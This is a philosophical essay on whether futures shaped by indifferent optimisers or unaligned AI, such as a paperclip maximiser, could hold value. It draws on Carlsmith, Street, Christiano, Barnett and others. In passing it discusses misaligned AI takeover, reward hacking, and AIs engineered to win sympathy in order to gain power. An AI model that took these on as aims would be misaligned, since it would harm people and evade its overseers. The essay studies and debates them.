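According to the argument from extreme optimisation, small differences in values become enormous under enough pressure. This applies to differences between people as well as between people and machines, so Carlsmith asks whether human beings are paperclippers relative to each other. Some of his friends would happily accept a universe of repeated bliss, or a life of illusion in an experience machine. If they would still accept either on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard their values would destroy everything of worth.

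Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take between those stations. The lines then split, with one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. Moral theories similarly agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, but they diverge when taken to extremes. In Alexander's caricature, utilitarianism leads to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and religious morality leads to people singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

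Carlsmith thinks many people, given absolute power, would create something far better than a universe of paperclips, so he wants to know which premise of the argument is wrong. If the argument were sound, two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Reading a book or falling in love might also change your values enough to make you a paperclipper next year by today's standards.

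One candidate is the assumption that people's values would still differ after reflection. They may instead converge, so that the hedonist and Yudkowsky would end up agreeing about experience machines. Carlsmith calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and Ana's trouble with two arguments about crystals gives some reason to doubt it.

Fragility may instead have limits. People have similar bodies and genes, and much of their upbringing is similar too, which may keep their ideal futures tolerable to one another. This seems likely to me for most people.

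The argument from extreme optimisation gives no figure for how much similarity is enough, so anyone who exempts human beings has to consider whether some machines would be exempt too.

Another reply is that the trouble arises when one agent rules everything and optimises without restraint. People have long lived with their differences partly because nobody has that much power. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that ordinary population growth fills the world with people who don't quite share your values, yet hardly anyone thinks they would personally be better off with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Carlsmith agrees that the balance of power matters, but warns that it isn't enough. A universe divided between a staple maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser would have no dictator, but nothing else about it would be good.

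People also tend to care, at least a little, about how things go for others by those others' own standards. Someone who controlled a whole galaxy could satisfy that concern with a very small share of its resources. The paperclip maximiser's score has no term for how things go for others.

Carlsmith's discussion also shows how someone could endorse a universe of paperclips without caring about paperclips. Negative utilitarians hold that only reducing suffering matters, and he notes that the extreme they would aim for is nothingness. A universe of paperclips contains no suffering, so by their values it is about as good as a universe can be. Value isn't fragile for them, since nearly any lifeless future would be as good, including one of bare rock. If there is some chance that reflection leads to their view, then q(*x*) for useless forms is at least that high. Most people would regard the endorsement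 of such a universe as a reason to reject the view.

### Would a capable process stay indifferent?

We have so far assumed that the process keeps its goal as it grows more powerful. Petersen argues that a superintelligence might not be able to keep its goal, because even "make paperclips" is too vague to follow. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts though it could never hold paper. Nor does it specify whether a clip counts once all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, has been turned into clips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

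It seems impossible for a machine to learn its final goal, because learning means correcting yourself by some standard. If the machine corrects its final goal by a further standard, then that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, because coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself. The machine adjusts its goals, beliefs and plans until they fit together, and any of them can be revised. For example, it would have to change a goal that both demands and forbids very small paperclips.

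From there he gets to ethics in three steps. The first is that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He relies on Street's point that someone who doesn't care about future Tuesdays is in conflict with herself. If she books a painful operation for a Tuesday, she needs to hire thugs to drag her there.

Next, Petersen argues that software has no sharp boundary between itself and others. A program can copy itself, merge with another program or rewrite most of its own code. Its earlier and later stages are joined by a shared purpose, which he calls a teleological thread. Finally, he extends the thread backwards to the people who designed the machine. The machine would work out why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted *useful* ones. Because their purposes overlap with other people's, it would then look for coherence among everybody's goals. Petersen thinks that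 this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The backward extension is hard to accept. An agent has an obvious reason to keep its future selves loyal to its goals, since that makes it more likely to achieve them, but this doesn't give it a reason to be loyal to its makers. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family vineyard can understand their hopes perfectly and still become a dentist. The machine could likewise treat its designers' purposes as facts about its history, useful for predicting what they will do next. Petersen concedes that coherence alone may not be enough, because of Gibbard's coherent Caligula, so he relies on the blurred boundary between agents. But a Caligula who saw no deep difference between himself and his victims might come to care less about himself instead of more about them.

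Petersen also admits that his argument fails for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, the machine would have nothing to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and in 2020 he called the comfort his argument offered "pretty cold". Even that 30% gives the four-step argument little support, because a machine that worked its way to ethics would no longer be indifferent, so its success would not be evidence that indifferent processes end well.

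### Seeing a reason and being moved by it

Some realists have a shorter argument. They hold that there are truths about what is worth pursuing, and that a superintelligence, being better than we are at discovering truths, would discover these and act on them. The last step depends on internalist realism, since an externalist such as Chappell can accept that a machine might know every moral truth and go on making paperclips.

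Bostrom replies that an agent can recognize a reason without being moved by it. His reply doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs never motivate by themselves. Even if some beliefs do, the machine might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing much like a belief or a desire. Even if anyone who fully grasped the moral facts would have to care about them, fully grasping them might require a faculty that a brilliant planner can lack.

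An internalist can answer that a machine without that faculty isn't fully rational. Bostrom would accept that use of the word, because he is trying to predict what powerful systems will do, and a planner that is irrational in this sense could still dismantle the planet.

In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains why intelligence might improve beliefs without improving goals. When a belief is wrong, "reality hits back". A machine with false beliefs about chemistry makes bad steel, notices, and corrects them. If its beliefs about chemistry are true but its final goals are terrible, it makes excellent steel, and nothing it observes gives it a reason to stop pursuing them. Realists may object that nobody discovers mathematical truths by having reality hit back either. That is fair, but realists have to explain why anyone would come to want something, and knowing a theorem doesn't make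 anyone want anything.

A maximiser might still have practical reasons to change its goals. Bostrom mentions an agent whose goals are visible to others and who could get better deals if they trusted it. It might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check that it had done so. People could then get some of what they value from a machine that initially had no interest in them, provided they had something it wanted.

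### Societies left to themselves

A society seems much more likely than a lone maximiser to reach a very good future, since its members care about more than one arbitrary goal. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether societies would reach such futures without special effort to steer them there. One way would be for most people to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, but the essay argues that this is unlikely even without a catastrophe or dictatorship. People could have all the time and advice they wanted and still reach different conclusions on reflection, or reach the right view and not care enough to act on it.

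The essay is more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose only a minority wants what is actually best, and the rest mainly want good lives for themselves and their families. The majority may care little about distant galaxies and give them up for little in return, so the minority could do a great deal of good there. But trade can go wrong if power is so concentrated that those who hold it don't need to trade, or if some groups win concessions by threatening to create things that others find horrible.

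Bargaining of this kind requires someone who cares about the good and has something to offer. A society can include such people even if most of its members are not like them, so it can reach a good future in a way that a lone indifferent process cannot. A paperclip maximiser that can take whatever it wants has no reason to trade with such people.

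## Human values also have arbitrary origins

Natural selection produced human beings, including their concern for a good future, without aiming at anything good. If the people who might bargain for such a future are willing to live by values that came about this way, it seems unfair of them to object to a universe of paperclips because it has the same kind of origin.

### The parity argument

This complaint can be set out in five steps:

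1. Natural selection had no regard for value.
2. Natural selection produced human values.
3. People treat those values as a standard for judging outcomes, and think they are right to do so.
4. So an indifferent origin does not disqualify what comes from it.
5. So a maximiser's future has as good a claim to be valuable as ours.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants. Yudkowsky points out that it has never numbed the pain of a dying gazelle, even though that pain no longer serves any purpose.

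The evidence for step 2 is less direct. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, compares common judgements with their opposites. Most people think they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness with kindness. Hardly anyone thinks kindness is a reason to harm the person who showed it. Creatures with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack their young, so they would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem somewhat inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

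Street thinks that animals inherit simple, wordless tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that in humans these tendencies influence beliefs alongside culture and reflection. She does not claim that anyone inherits a belief about gratitude. If people had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that the details are speculative, but step 2 depends only on the rough outline.

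Step 4 follows if people are right to rely on their values, but step 5 is a stronger claim than step 4 supports. A museum that opens its exhibitions to amateurs can no longer reject a painting because an amateur made it, but it can still reject the painting because it is bad.

The comparison between natural selection and the maximiser is also uneven. If natural selection maximised anything, it was copies of genes, and nobody judges the world by how many of those it contains. Love and curiosity survived because they helped with the copying. Paperclips correspond to the copies of genes, and love corresponds to whatever the machine made along the way. A universe that contains only paperclips has none of those other things in it.

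### A standard and what it measures

In the 1790s French surveyors tried to make the metre one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. The platinum bar that became the standard was about a fifth of a millimetre too short, but it was still one metre long by definition because people had agreed to measure other things against it. That agreement did not make other rods a metre long if they were cut to the wrong length.

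The main reply to the parity argument relies on the same distinction. Natural selection helped to produce the initial standard, which is the idealised values of the people who existed before the maximiser ran. The paperclip universe is one of the things we use that standard to judge. People can reject that universe because nobody lives there, without mentioning its origin.

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky writes that "love has to enter the universe somehow, starting from non-love". If starting from something indifferent made a value worthless, every value would be worthless, because the universe once contained no minds.

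Yudkowsky also denies that an evolved origin counts in a value's favour. Suppose a man objects to interracial marriage because it disgusts him, and calls this disgust a moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has to obey an intuition merely because they have it, and that a marriage between consenting people hurts no one. The man can examine his disgust against everything else he cares about. A value's origin therefore doesn't settle its authority either way.

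### The Pebblesorters

Creatures with very different values could also, it seems, give this reply. Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a fictional species, the Pebblesorters, who care above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which is always a prime number. They start building an artificial intelligence and assume that a sufficiently clever machine will come to prefer correct heaps, such as those of 101 or 103 pebbles. They think a machine that wanted heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be dangerous.

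A Pebblesorter can answer the parity argument by saying that evolution produced its standard, and that by this standard a galaxy of happy people with no heaps is a waste. A paperclip maximiser could give the same answer, if it makes evaluations at all.

Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry. He says sorting pebbles is "p-right" and saving a child is right. In his view, humans and Pebblesorters can agree on both of these facts, and they disagree only about what to do.

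Yudkowsky's theory ties "right" to the speaker's actual values, so the murder pill doesn't change what is right. Street calls this move "rigidifying". Other creatures can do the same with their own word, and the two groups then mean different things. Neither can properly accuse the other of a mistake, so Street counts such theories as antirealist. She also counts Railton's theory as antirealist, because it implies that a long life would stop being part of Ann's good if her attitudes changed so much that, even with full information, she would no longer want to want one.

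Let *k* be the idealised mind of a Pebblesorter. Then V(*m₀*, heaps) is unfavourable and V(*k*, heaps) is favourable, while for a galaxy of happy people the verdicts are reversed. No neutral judge could settle the disagreement, because a judge with no values would have no reason to prefer either outcome, and a judge with values would be one more mind with its own standard.

This gives people a reason to change their verdict only if the two sides are answering the same question. If two diners add up a bill and get different totals, both should become less confident, because the bill has one correct total. But the existence of people who play draughts is no evidence that your last chess move was illegal. On Yudkowsky's theory, we and the Pebblesorters are likewise answering different questions, so their confidence about heaps is no evidence that we are wrong about children.

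Preferring your own standard when no neutral judge supports it may still seem unfair, but only because you value impartiality, a human value that the Pebblesorters may not share. Impartiality could still lead a person, for example, to leave the Pebblesorters a moon's worth of pebbles, out of concern that they would be miserable without their heaps. This concern gives no reason to create a universe of useless forms, because there is nobody in it to be miserable.

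Even if a neutral authority existed, it might not settle the matter. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do would not settle what to do. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a great light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness, you would still have to decide whether to follow it.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

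Realists can't dismiss the Pebblesorters so easily. They think humans and Pebblesorters are answering the same question, so they have to explain how creatures shaped by natural selection came to know the answer. Street's dilemma concerns how selection pressures relate to the independent truths about value.

Suppose the realist says that natural selection's influence on human values has no relation to the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. In the same way, human beliefs about value could be true only by luck, so most of them are probably false. The realist may answer that people can correct these errors by reflecting. Street replies that people can only test some of their values against others. If natural selection has distorted all their values, it has distorted the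 ones they use for testing too.

The alternative is that natural selection tracked the truth. Parfit suggested that our ancestors may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one, which she calls the adaptive link account, is better. On her account, parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. This explanation doesn't need any moral truths. It is also much less clear how noticing an independent moral truth would help an animal survive than how noticing a predator would. Street's account also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring members of one's own group, which a truth-tracking account can hardly explain by saying that they are correct.

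Some philosophers think the realist has better options. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to tracking fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's kind of realism can do without tracking but runs into another version of the dilemma.

A realist might also compare moral knowledge to astrophysics. Natural selection didn't favour people for their skill at astrophysics, which grew out of other abilities. Street replies that those abilities already included some capacity to discover facts about the physical world. If moral knowledge grew out of a similar basic capacity to grasp moral truths, the realist has to explain where that capacity came from. Street thinks it would have to be highly specialised, like an eye, so it would be astonishing if it appeared by accident. Her reply assumes that moral knowledge requires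 a special faculty. A realist who thinks general reasoning is enough will reject the comparison with an eye, but must still explain why people reason from roughly the right starting points.

A realist who denies any relation between the process that shaped human values and the truth about value, but is confident that those values are mostly correct, is claiming that an indifferent process was vindicated by coincidence. This is the conclusion of the four-step argument, applied to human values instead of paperclips. Such a realist can't reject the maximiser's future by saying that indifferent processes never succeed. They can say that success is very unlikely, but then the same is true of human values, because there are so many possible judgements about value. Street's examples include the view that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

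### Third factors

Realists can explain the match between human values and moral truth by finding a third factor connected to both. Similarly, two clocks in separate rooms may show the same time because the same person set them both. The match isn't a coincidence, even though neither clock affects the other.

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) uses evolution to explain how beliefs about value could tend to be true even though moral truths had no influence on natural selection. He assumes that survival is good. Natural selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, and those things tend to be good if survival is good. Enoch calls this match between what creatures value and what is good a pre-established harmony.

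In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses pleasure and pain instead. People who enjoyed nourishing food and their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more descendants, who inherited the enjoyment and came to believe that what they enjoyed was good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, those beliefs are usually true. Skarsaune says that evolution created the value and the attitude at the same time. It made certain things pleasant, and their pleasantness made them good, though evolution didn't make pleasure itself good.

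An obvious objection is that natural selection also shaped the belief that pleasure is good, so the realist can't take that belief for granted. A Pebblesorter could assume that prime-numbered heaps are good, and then explain just as neatly how evolution had led its species to the truth. Skarsaune replies that if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, natural selection has pushed people towards the truth where its influence is strongest. If not, most of our beliefs about value are probably false, and Skarsaune thinks a realist can admit this without embarrassment. This reply is consistent, but it gives no independent evidence about whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad.

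Street had already questioned whether the badness of pain is independent of our attitudes. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before, but that it no longer bothers them. If a sensation can be pain even though the person doesn't mind it, it's hard to see why that person must have a reason to stop it. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Thomas Nagel and Parfit said only that value is independent of our beliefs and judgements, not that it is independent of the liking or disliking involved in pleasure and pain.

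*Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* also discusses Katia Vavova's objection that evolutionary debunking can succeed only by leading to scepticism about everything. If people may not rely on any moral belief when checking whether their moral beliefs are reliable, a similar rule would stop them from relying on their senses when checking their eyesight.

Even if a third-factor explanation works for human values, it doesn't vindicate the paperclip universe. On Enoch's assumption, natural selection achieves something good by producing creatures that survive, and on Skarsaune's, by producing creatures that enjoy things. A maximiser that leaves no living creatures achieves nothing good on either assumption.

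Street's solution is to give up realism. If what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, natural selection helped determine what is valuable by shaping those attitudes, so it didn't have to match them to an independent standard. This suits the idealising subjectivist, who can accept that human values arose without regard for value and still use them to condemn the paperclip universe.

### Choosing values for a machine

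Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) use this example, adapted from Richard Joyce, to explain how evolutionary debunking is supposed to work. They then ask what it would imply for people who have to choose an AI system's values.

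If a debunking argument applied to every human value, the designers would have no values they could rely on. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not avoid the problem. Dale and Saad point out that preferring this instruction to another is itself a value judgement, so the argument would apply to it too.

Most debunking arguments are narrower. Philosophers have used them against the desire for retribution, egoism and favouring one's own species. The last of these arguments might leave designers unsure how humans' moral standing compares with that of AI systems. Dale and Saad suggest that designers might correct the doubtful value, rely on other values, or use the machine only where the doubtful value makes no difference. They also distinguish small errors, which might still lead to a tolerable result, from errors so deep that building in human values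 would cause a moral catastrophe.

Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial", but think even an unsound one could matter. An engineer with misleading evidence that her values are unreliable shouldn't simply build them into a machine, and a machine might change its own values after considering such an argument. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, which usually means giving several moral views a share of influence.

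The arbitrary origin of human values doesn't make paperclips more likely to be good. Losing your reason to think that baobabs are native to Australia gives you no reason to think that they are native to Norway. And if an indifferent origin discredits human values, it discredits the maximiser's values as well. The parity argument would then show that neither standard has authority, not that the maximiser's future is as good as ours.

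In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a reason to think that evolved values are less arbitrary than a liking for paperclips. A living thing must keep repairing and rebuilding itself to survive, so some things help it and others threaten it. Heylighen takes this to be the origin of value. Natural selection then equipped organisms with internal substitutes for itself, which he calls "vicarious selectors". A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. This explains why living things have preferences, but it doesn't show that their preferences are good ones, since a lion that kills another lion's cubs also has evolved preferences.

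Heylighen argues that language models are different because they produce text for people and get their goals from users' prompts. In his view, they have no drive to preserve themselves or dominate anyone, but they absorb human values from their training text. He concludes that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He adds that any intelligence without values to determine what is relevant would face too many possibilities to calculate what to do.

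If Heylighen is right, a language model is not an indifferent process, and the parity argument doesn't apply to it. But human writing contains plenty of cruelty, and a system can learn what people value without acting on it. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which an AI agent in training exploits a loophole in its scoring system. An agent can do that without any drive to survive, so lacking one doesn't guarantee that it will pursue what people value.

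### Origins that support a value

Learning where a value came from can also strengthen a person's confidence in it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave such a history of truthfulness in his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*. He imagined a simple community whose members need to share information because no one can be everywhere at once. Someone up a tree may see a leopard that the people below cannot. The community needs its members to form accurate beliefs and report them sincerely. But it can't rely on people who are honest only when it benefits them, so its members have to value truthfulness for its own sake.

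Matthieu Queloz, who has developed Williams's method, calls functions like this self-effacing, because the value serves the function only if people hold it for other reasons. Someone who learns this history of truthfulness can remain truthful, and may even think more highly of truthfulness.

Usefulness alone isn't enough for this kind of support. Favouring one's own group was useful too, because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. But a person who doesn't care about spreading their ancestors' genes may find the preference less attractive after learning this history. A history can also undermine a value that depends on a false belief about its origin. A nobleman who thinks God chose his family to rule has less reason to think so once he learns that his great-grandfather bought the title.

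Even a history that supports a value may not satisfy a realist, because a value can be useful without being correct. Such histories also cannot replace the missing neutral judge, since they support a value only for someone who shares the need behind it. For example, people value paperclips because they have loose papers to hold together. That is a good reason to want some paperclips, but only while there are people with papers to hold together.

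## Futures shaped by minds with other aims

A conscious machine might want paperclips for their own sake, even with no papers to clip, and enjoy making them. A universe with that machine in it would contain more than useless objects. Several writers think we should judge such a universe more kindly than a lifeless one.

According to *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a prevailing approach to improving the future is to avoid outcomes of roughly zero value, such as human extinction or misaligned AI takeover. A misaligned AI might leave only paperclips, but it might also start a civilisation like Arun's, whose machines form lasting partnerships as well as making paperclips.

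Someone in an online discussion suggested that a universe filled with paperclips could be good as long as the AI enjoyed making them. On this view, all the value comes from the AI's enjoyment. The universe would be just as good if the AI had enjoyed making staples instead, and the paperclips would have no value if it had felt nothing.

Adding minds can also make a universe worse. A superintelligence that didn't care about suffering might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. Most people would prefer a universe containing only paperclips to one that also contained trillions of suffering workers making them.

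### Good successors

In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when it would be reasonable to be content with an unaligned AI. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If the future under an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. An AI whose future was worth 0.5 would not qualify, though that future would be far better than extinction.

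Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover about 25% of the expected value people would lose by failing to build aligned AI. He said that more thought could lower his estimate to zero or raise it above 90%.

Christiano distinguishes between an AI being a *moral patient*, meaning it can suffer in a way that matters morally, and an AI having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. A conscious machine might suffer if people mistreated it, and still want nothing but paperclips. People would have a reason to treat it kindly but no reason to give it the galaxies. He thinks an AI's preferences matter more in the long run, because they determine what it does with everything it controls.

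Many people feel we should be happy for our AI "descendants", whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange equivalent of profit. He says neither comparison is close enough to settle anything.

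Sympathy is also easy to exploit. Companies may soon be able to design AIs to attract it, and an AI with PepsiCo's aims could become better than people at seeming human. Anyone who objected to giving it power would look like a moral monster. Christiano admits that people could also make the opposite mistake, since they have often been terrible to creatures that deserved sympathy. He wants people to find out what a particular AI is like before deciding.

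### Swapping worlds

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He begins with the golden rule. He would hesitate to harm the inhabitants of Alpha Centauri for much the same reasons he would hesitate to harm the people of another country. If alignment is very hard, humanity's relation to an unaligned AI may be similar, since we have the power only because we got here first. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did.

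He then develops the idea into a proposal that he himself calls completely insane:

1. A civilisation simulates a planet like its own and lets evolution run, restarting if necessary, until intelligent life builds a civilisation there.
2. When the simulated people are slightly less advanced than the simulators, the simulators show them the real world and give them control of it. The simulated people run on computers, so they think much faster and have an easier alignment problem of their own.
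3. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds. Christiano thinks that would be much better than each of them accepting a 10% risk of extinction.
4. Selfish civilisations could take another world and keep their own. So the simulators test the simulated people, and hand over control only to those who would have done the same in the simulators' position.

If one civilisation in ten passed the test, the simulators would need about ten attempts, so the cost would be ten times as high.

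Christiano offers a reason to give up your world that doesn't depend on caring about the strangers elsewhere who might do the same. You can't tell whether you are outside a simulation, deciding whether to let others out, or inside one, being tested on whether you would. If you are inside, being willing to hand over control is how you get out.

The argument depends on other civilisations existing. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom thinks they probably do. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it, and if the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

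The simulators can't select for generosity alone, because giving control to a civilisation that would hand it to absolutely anyone would be as bad as giving it to a civilisation chosen at random. They therefore have to check whether the candidates would do their own checking. They can't just watch, because the candidates would need to simulate a third civilisation, and all that computation would run on the simulators' machines. One commenter thought that predicting the candidates' behaviour might be as difficult as alignment. Christiano replied that the simulators could put the same aliens in many different situations, and could probably recruit some of them to explain the others.

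Reciprocity gives no support to a universe of useless forms, such as paperclips, because it requires someone who might have been in our position and would have treated us as we treat them. Paperclips can't return a favour, and a paperclip maximiser would accept our world but give up its own only if that led to more paperclips.

### Is a good successor already aligned?

Another commenter objected that the proposal tacitly assumes alignment. If you would rather give the universe to these simulated people than run a 10% risk of extinction, you must expect them to do things you value, which means they are aligned with you whether or not anyone designed them to be.

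Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is *trying* to do what its operator wants. An assistant who buys you apples because it wrongly believes you prefer them to oranges is aligned in this sense, but aliens who had never heard of you would not be, even if they happened to give you oranges.

The commenter is right in substance, though. The evolution inside the simulation operates without regard for value, but the simulators select the products that are nice, so the procedure as a whole tracks value. Christiano would still much prefer an aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

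### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs than Christiano is. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he asks how they look to a total utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. Whether the satisfied preferences belong to humans or machines does not matter in itself to a total utilitarian, and an AI will try to satisfy some preferences whether or not it is aligned. So alignment matters to the total utilitarian only if it leads to a future with more conscious beings, or happier ones.

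Barnett sees no strong reason to think it would. Many people believe that both octopuses and humans are conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it probably isn't rare, and complex machines may well have it. A strange goal doesn't rule out value either. Barnett finds one person's desire for a luxury wristwatch no more worthy than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but the satisfaction of getting either could be valuable.

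Barnett also doubts that aligned AIs would be especially keen to create happy beings, because most humans aren't. Few people are total utilitarians, and people mostly breed animals to eat them. Many also want to preserve wild land, which an unaligned AI might cover with data centres full of happy minds. He concludes that alignment is plausibly about neutral by total utilitarian standards, and that an unaligned future could even be better. He doesn't conclude that human extinction would be acceptable, since it would kill everyone alive, and he thinks alignment is worth pursuing for their sake.

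A critic replied that most of the value in a future would come from agents who set out to create it. A computer designed to run the best possible experiences could produce far more welfare than the same computer doing ordinary work, even if that work was satisfying. The important question is then who would build such computers, and he expected thoughtful humans to do so more often than AIs. But he also said in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that his list of considerations did not make a clear and strong case that unaligned AI is less valuable.

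Another commenter offered a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible values, humans hold 1,000 of them, and utilitarianism is one of the 1,000. An aligned AI gives each human value equal weight, so utilitarianism gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds *S* values drawn at random from the million and weights them equally. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and its weight if it is there is 1/*S*, so its expected weight is

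(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000

The aligned AI does a thousand times better, however large *S* is.

The result depends on drawing the AI's values at random. Barnett, like Heylighen, expects AIs to pick up many of their values from human writing, though he admits they might not. If the AI draws half its values from the thousand human values and half from the full million, the expected weight of utilitarianism is about 1/2,000, and the aligned AI does only twice as well as this one.

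Barnett also asked whether the commenter was equally worried about the next generation of humans, whose values nobody can guarantee either; utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed 500 years ago. The commenter said he would worry if future people believed in glorious war and slavery, but that he expected to have more in common with them than with an unaligned AI.

Barnett's hedonistic argument applies only to universes with conscious beings in them. A preference utilitarian, who cares about satisfied preferences even when nobody feels anything, could make a similar case for a universe without them. If an unconscious maximiser has preferences, its paperclips satisfy them, and that would count in favour of a universe of useless forms. The preference utilitarian would still have to subtract the thwarted preferences of everyone the machine killed. Carlsmith thinks pure preference utilitarianism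 fails, partly because of what it implies about paperclippers and sadists.

People who see some value in unaligned AI may still prefer that Earth never send anything into space. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked whether the value of a future under a misaligned AI "rounds to zero". One commenter rated such a future somewhat worse than one with no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, because aliens might have made better use of the room. The commenter still thought it much better than a universe whose resources nobody ever used on a large scale. Perhaps half of the misaligned future's value would come from the AI itself and half from acausal trade, meaning bargains between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices.

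### Tolerance as a value

Someone who hopes for strange machine civilisations may think that trying to control the outcome is narrow-minded. Nate Soares, who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, has the hopes without accepting the conclusion. He believes machines can be people. He wants humanity's descendants to have goals that would bewilder him, and wants us to meet aliens who strain our idea of what is good. He nevertheless expects that the AI people are likely to build would turn the reachable universe into a wasteland. His argument, which is also Yudkowsky's, runs roughly as follows:

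1. Wanting many kinds of minds to flourish is itself a preference about the future.
2. An agent without this preference won't make room for other minds unless doing so serves some other goal.
3. Most possible agents don't have it.
4. So a tolerant person has a reason to make sure that whoever controls the future is tolerant too, and shouldn't leave it to chance.

A strong reply to anyone who supports the paperclip maximiser in the name of diversity is that a universe of identical paperclips is about as uniform as a universe can be. Tolerance also has to exclude something, because someone who welcomed every set of values equally, including those of agents who wipe out all the others, would have no preference about the future at all.

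The third step is the weakest. It may well be true of possible agents in general, but people will not pick one at random. Barnett can accept every other step and argue that machines trained on human writing would probably pick up some human tolerance. Soares thinks poorly of current methods of building AI, and expects a misaligned AI to produce a much worse future than a random alien species would. He is less sure how the aliens would compare with unaided humans. He calls his probabilities for all this off the cuff.

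Even if Barnett is right about the machines, the tolerant person's hope depends on which values the machines would absorb, so there is reason to check what those values are.

### Value in complexity and novelty

Perhaps any advanced civilisation would produce something worth having, whatever its aims. Slimepriestess, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, complains that the paperclip example makes alien values look emptier than they are likely to be. She points out that people often admire things they would never choose. Someone who doesn't collect stamps may find a collection beautiful, and someone who dislikes death metal may appreciate the skill in it. Mozart might have hated modern electronic music and still recognised its composers as fellow musicians. She thinks novelty is part of being an agent, so she expects to find some of her own values in whatever a very alien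 mind considered wonderful.

Her examples all involve makers who care about what they make and an audience that can learn to see why they care. She doesn't extend the point to ordinary paperclips, which she calls a kind of "anti-art", like bank statements. She imagines a more appealing paperclipper for whom each clip is unique and records an idea or a moment in its life. Such clips might be worth keeping, but they would be more like diaries than useless forms.

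A maximiser has little reason to make clips like that. Once it has found the cheapest design that counts, any variation wastes metal.

Complexity on its own is also a poor guide to value. Mathematicians often measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. A universe of identical paperclips scores very low, because the program only has to describe one clip and specify where the copies go. A cloud of gas with its atoms scattered at random scores extremely high, because no program can do much better than list the position of every atom. If complexity determined value, the gas would be better than a city of the same size. A defender can say that only *organised* complexity counts, but then has to explain which kinds of organisation are valuable, since a torturer's methods might be both well organised and new.

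A reader of Christiano's essay thought it wouldn't be so bad if human civilisation left a permanent mark on the universe, even one made of paperclips. He expected the values of his descendants in a million years to look just as ridiculous to him. Another reader replied with the example of a caveman who is shown a modern town. The caveman sees no caves or campfires and concludes that people have lost everything he cares about. Once he learns what houses and heating are for, he realises that people now have more of what he cares about.

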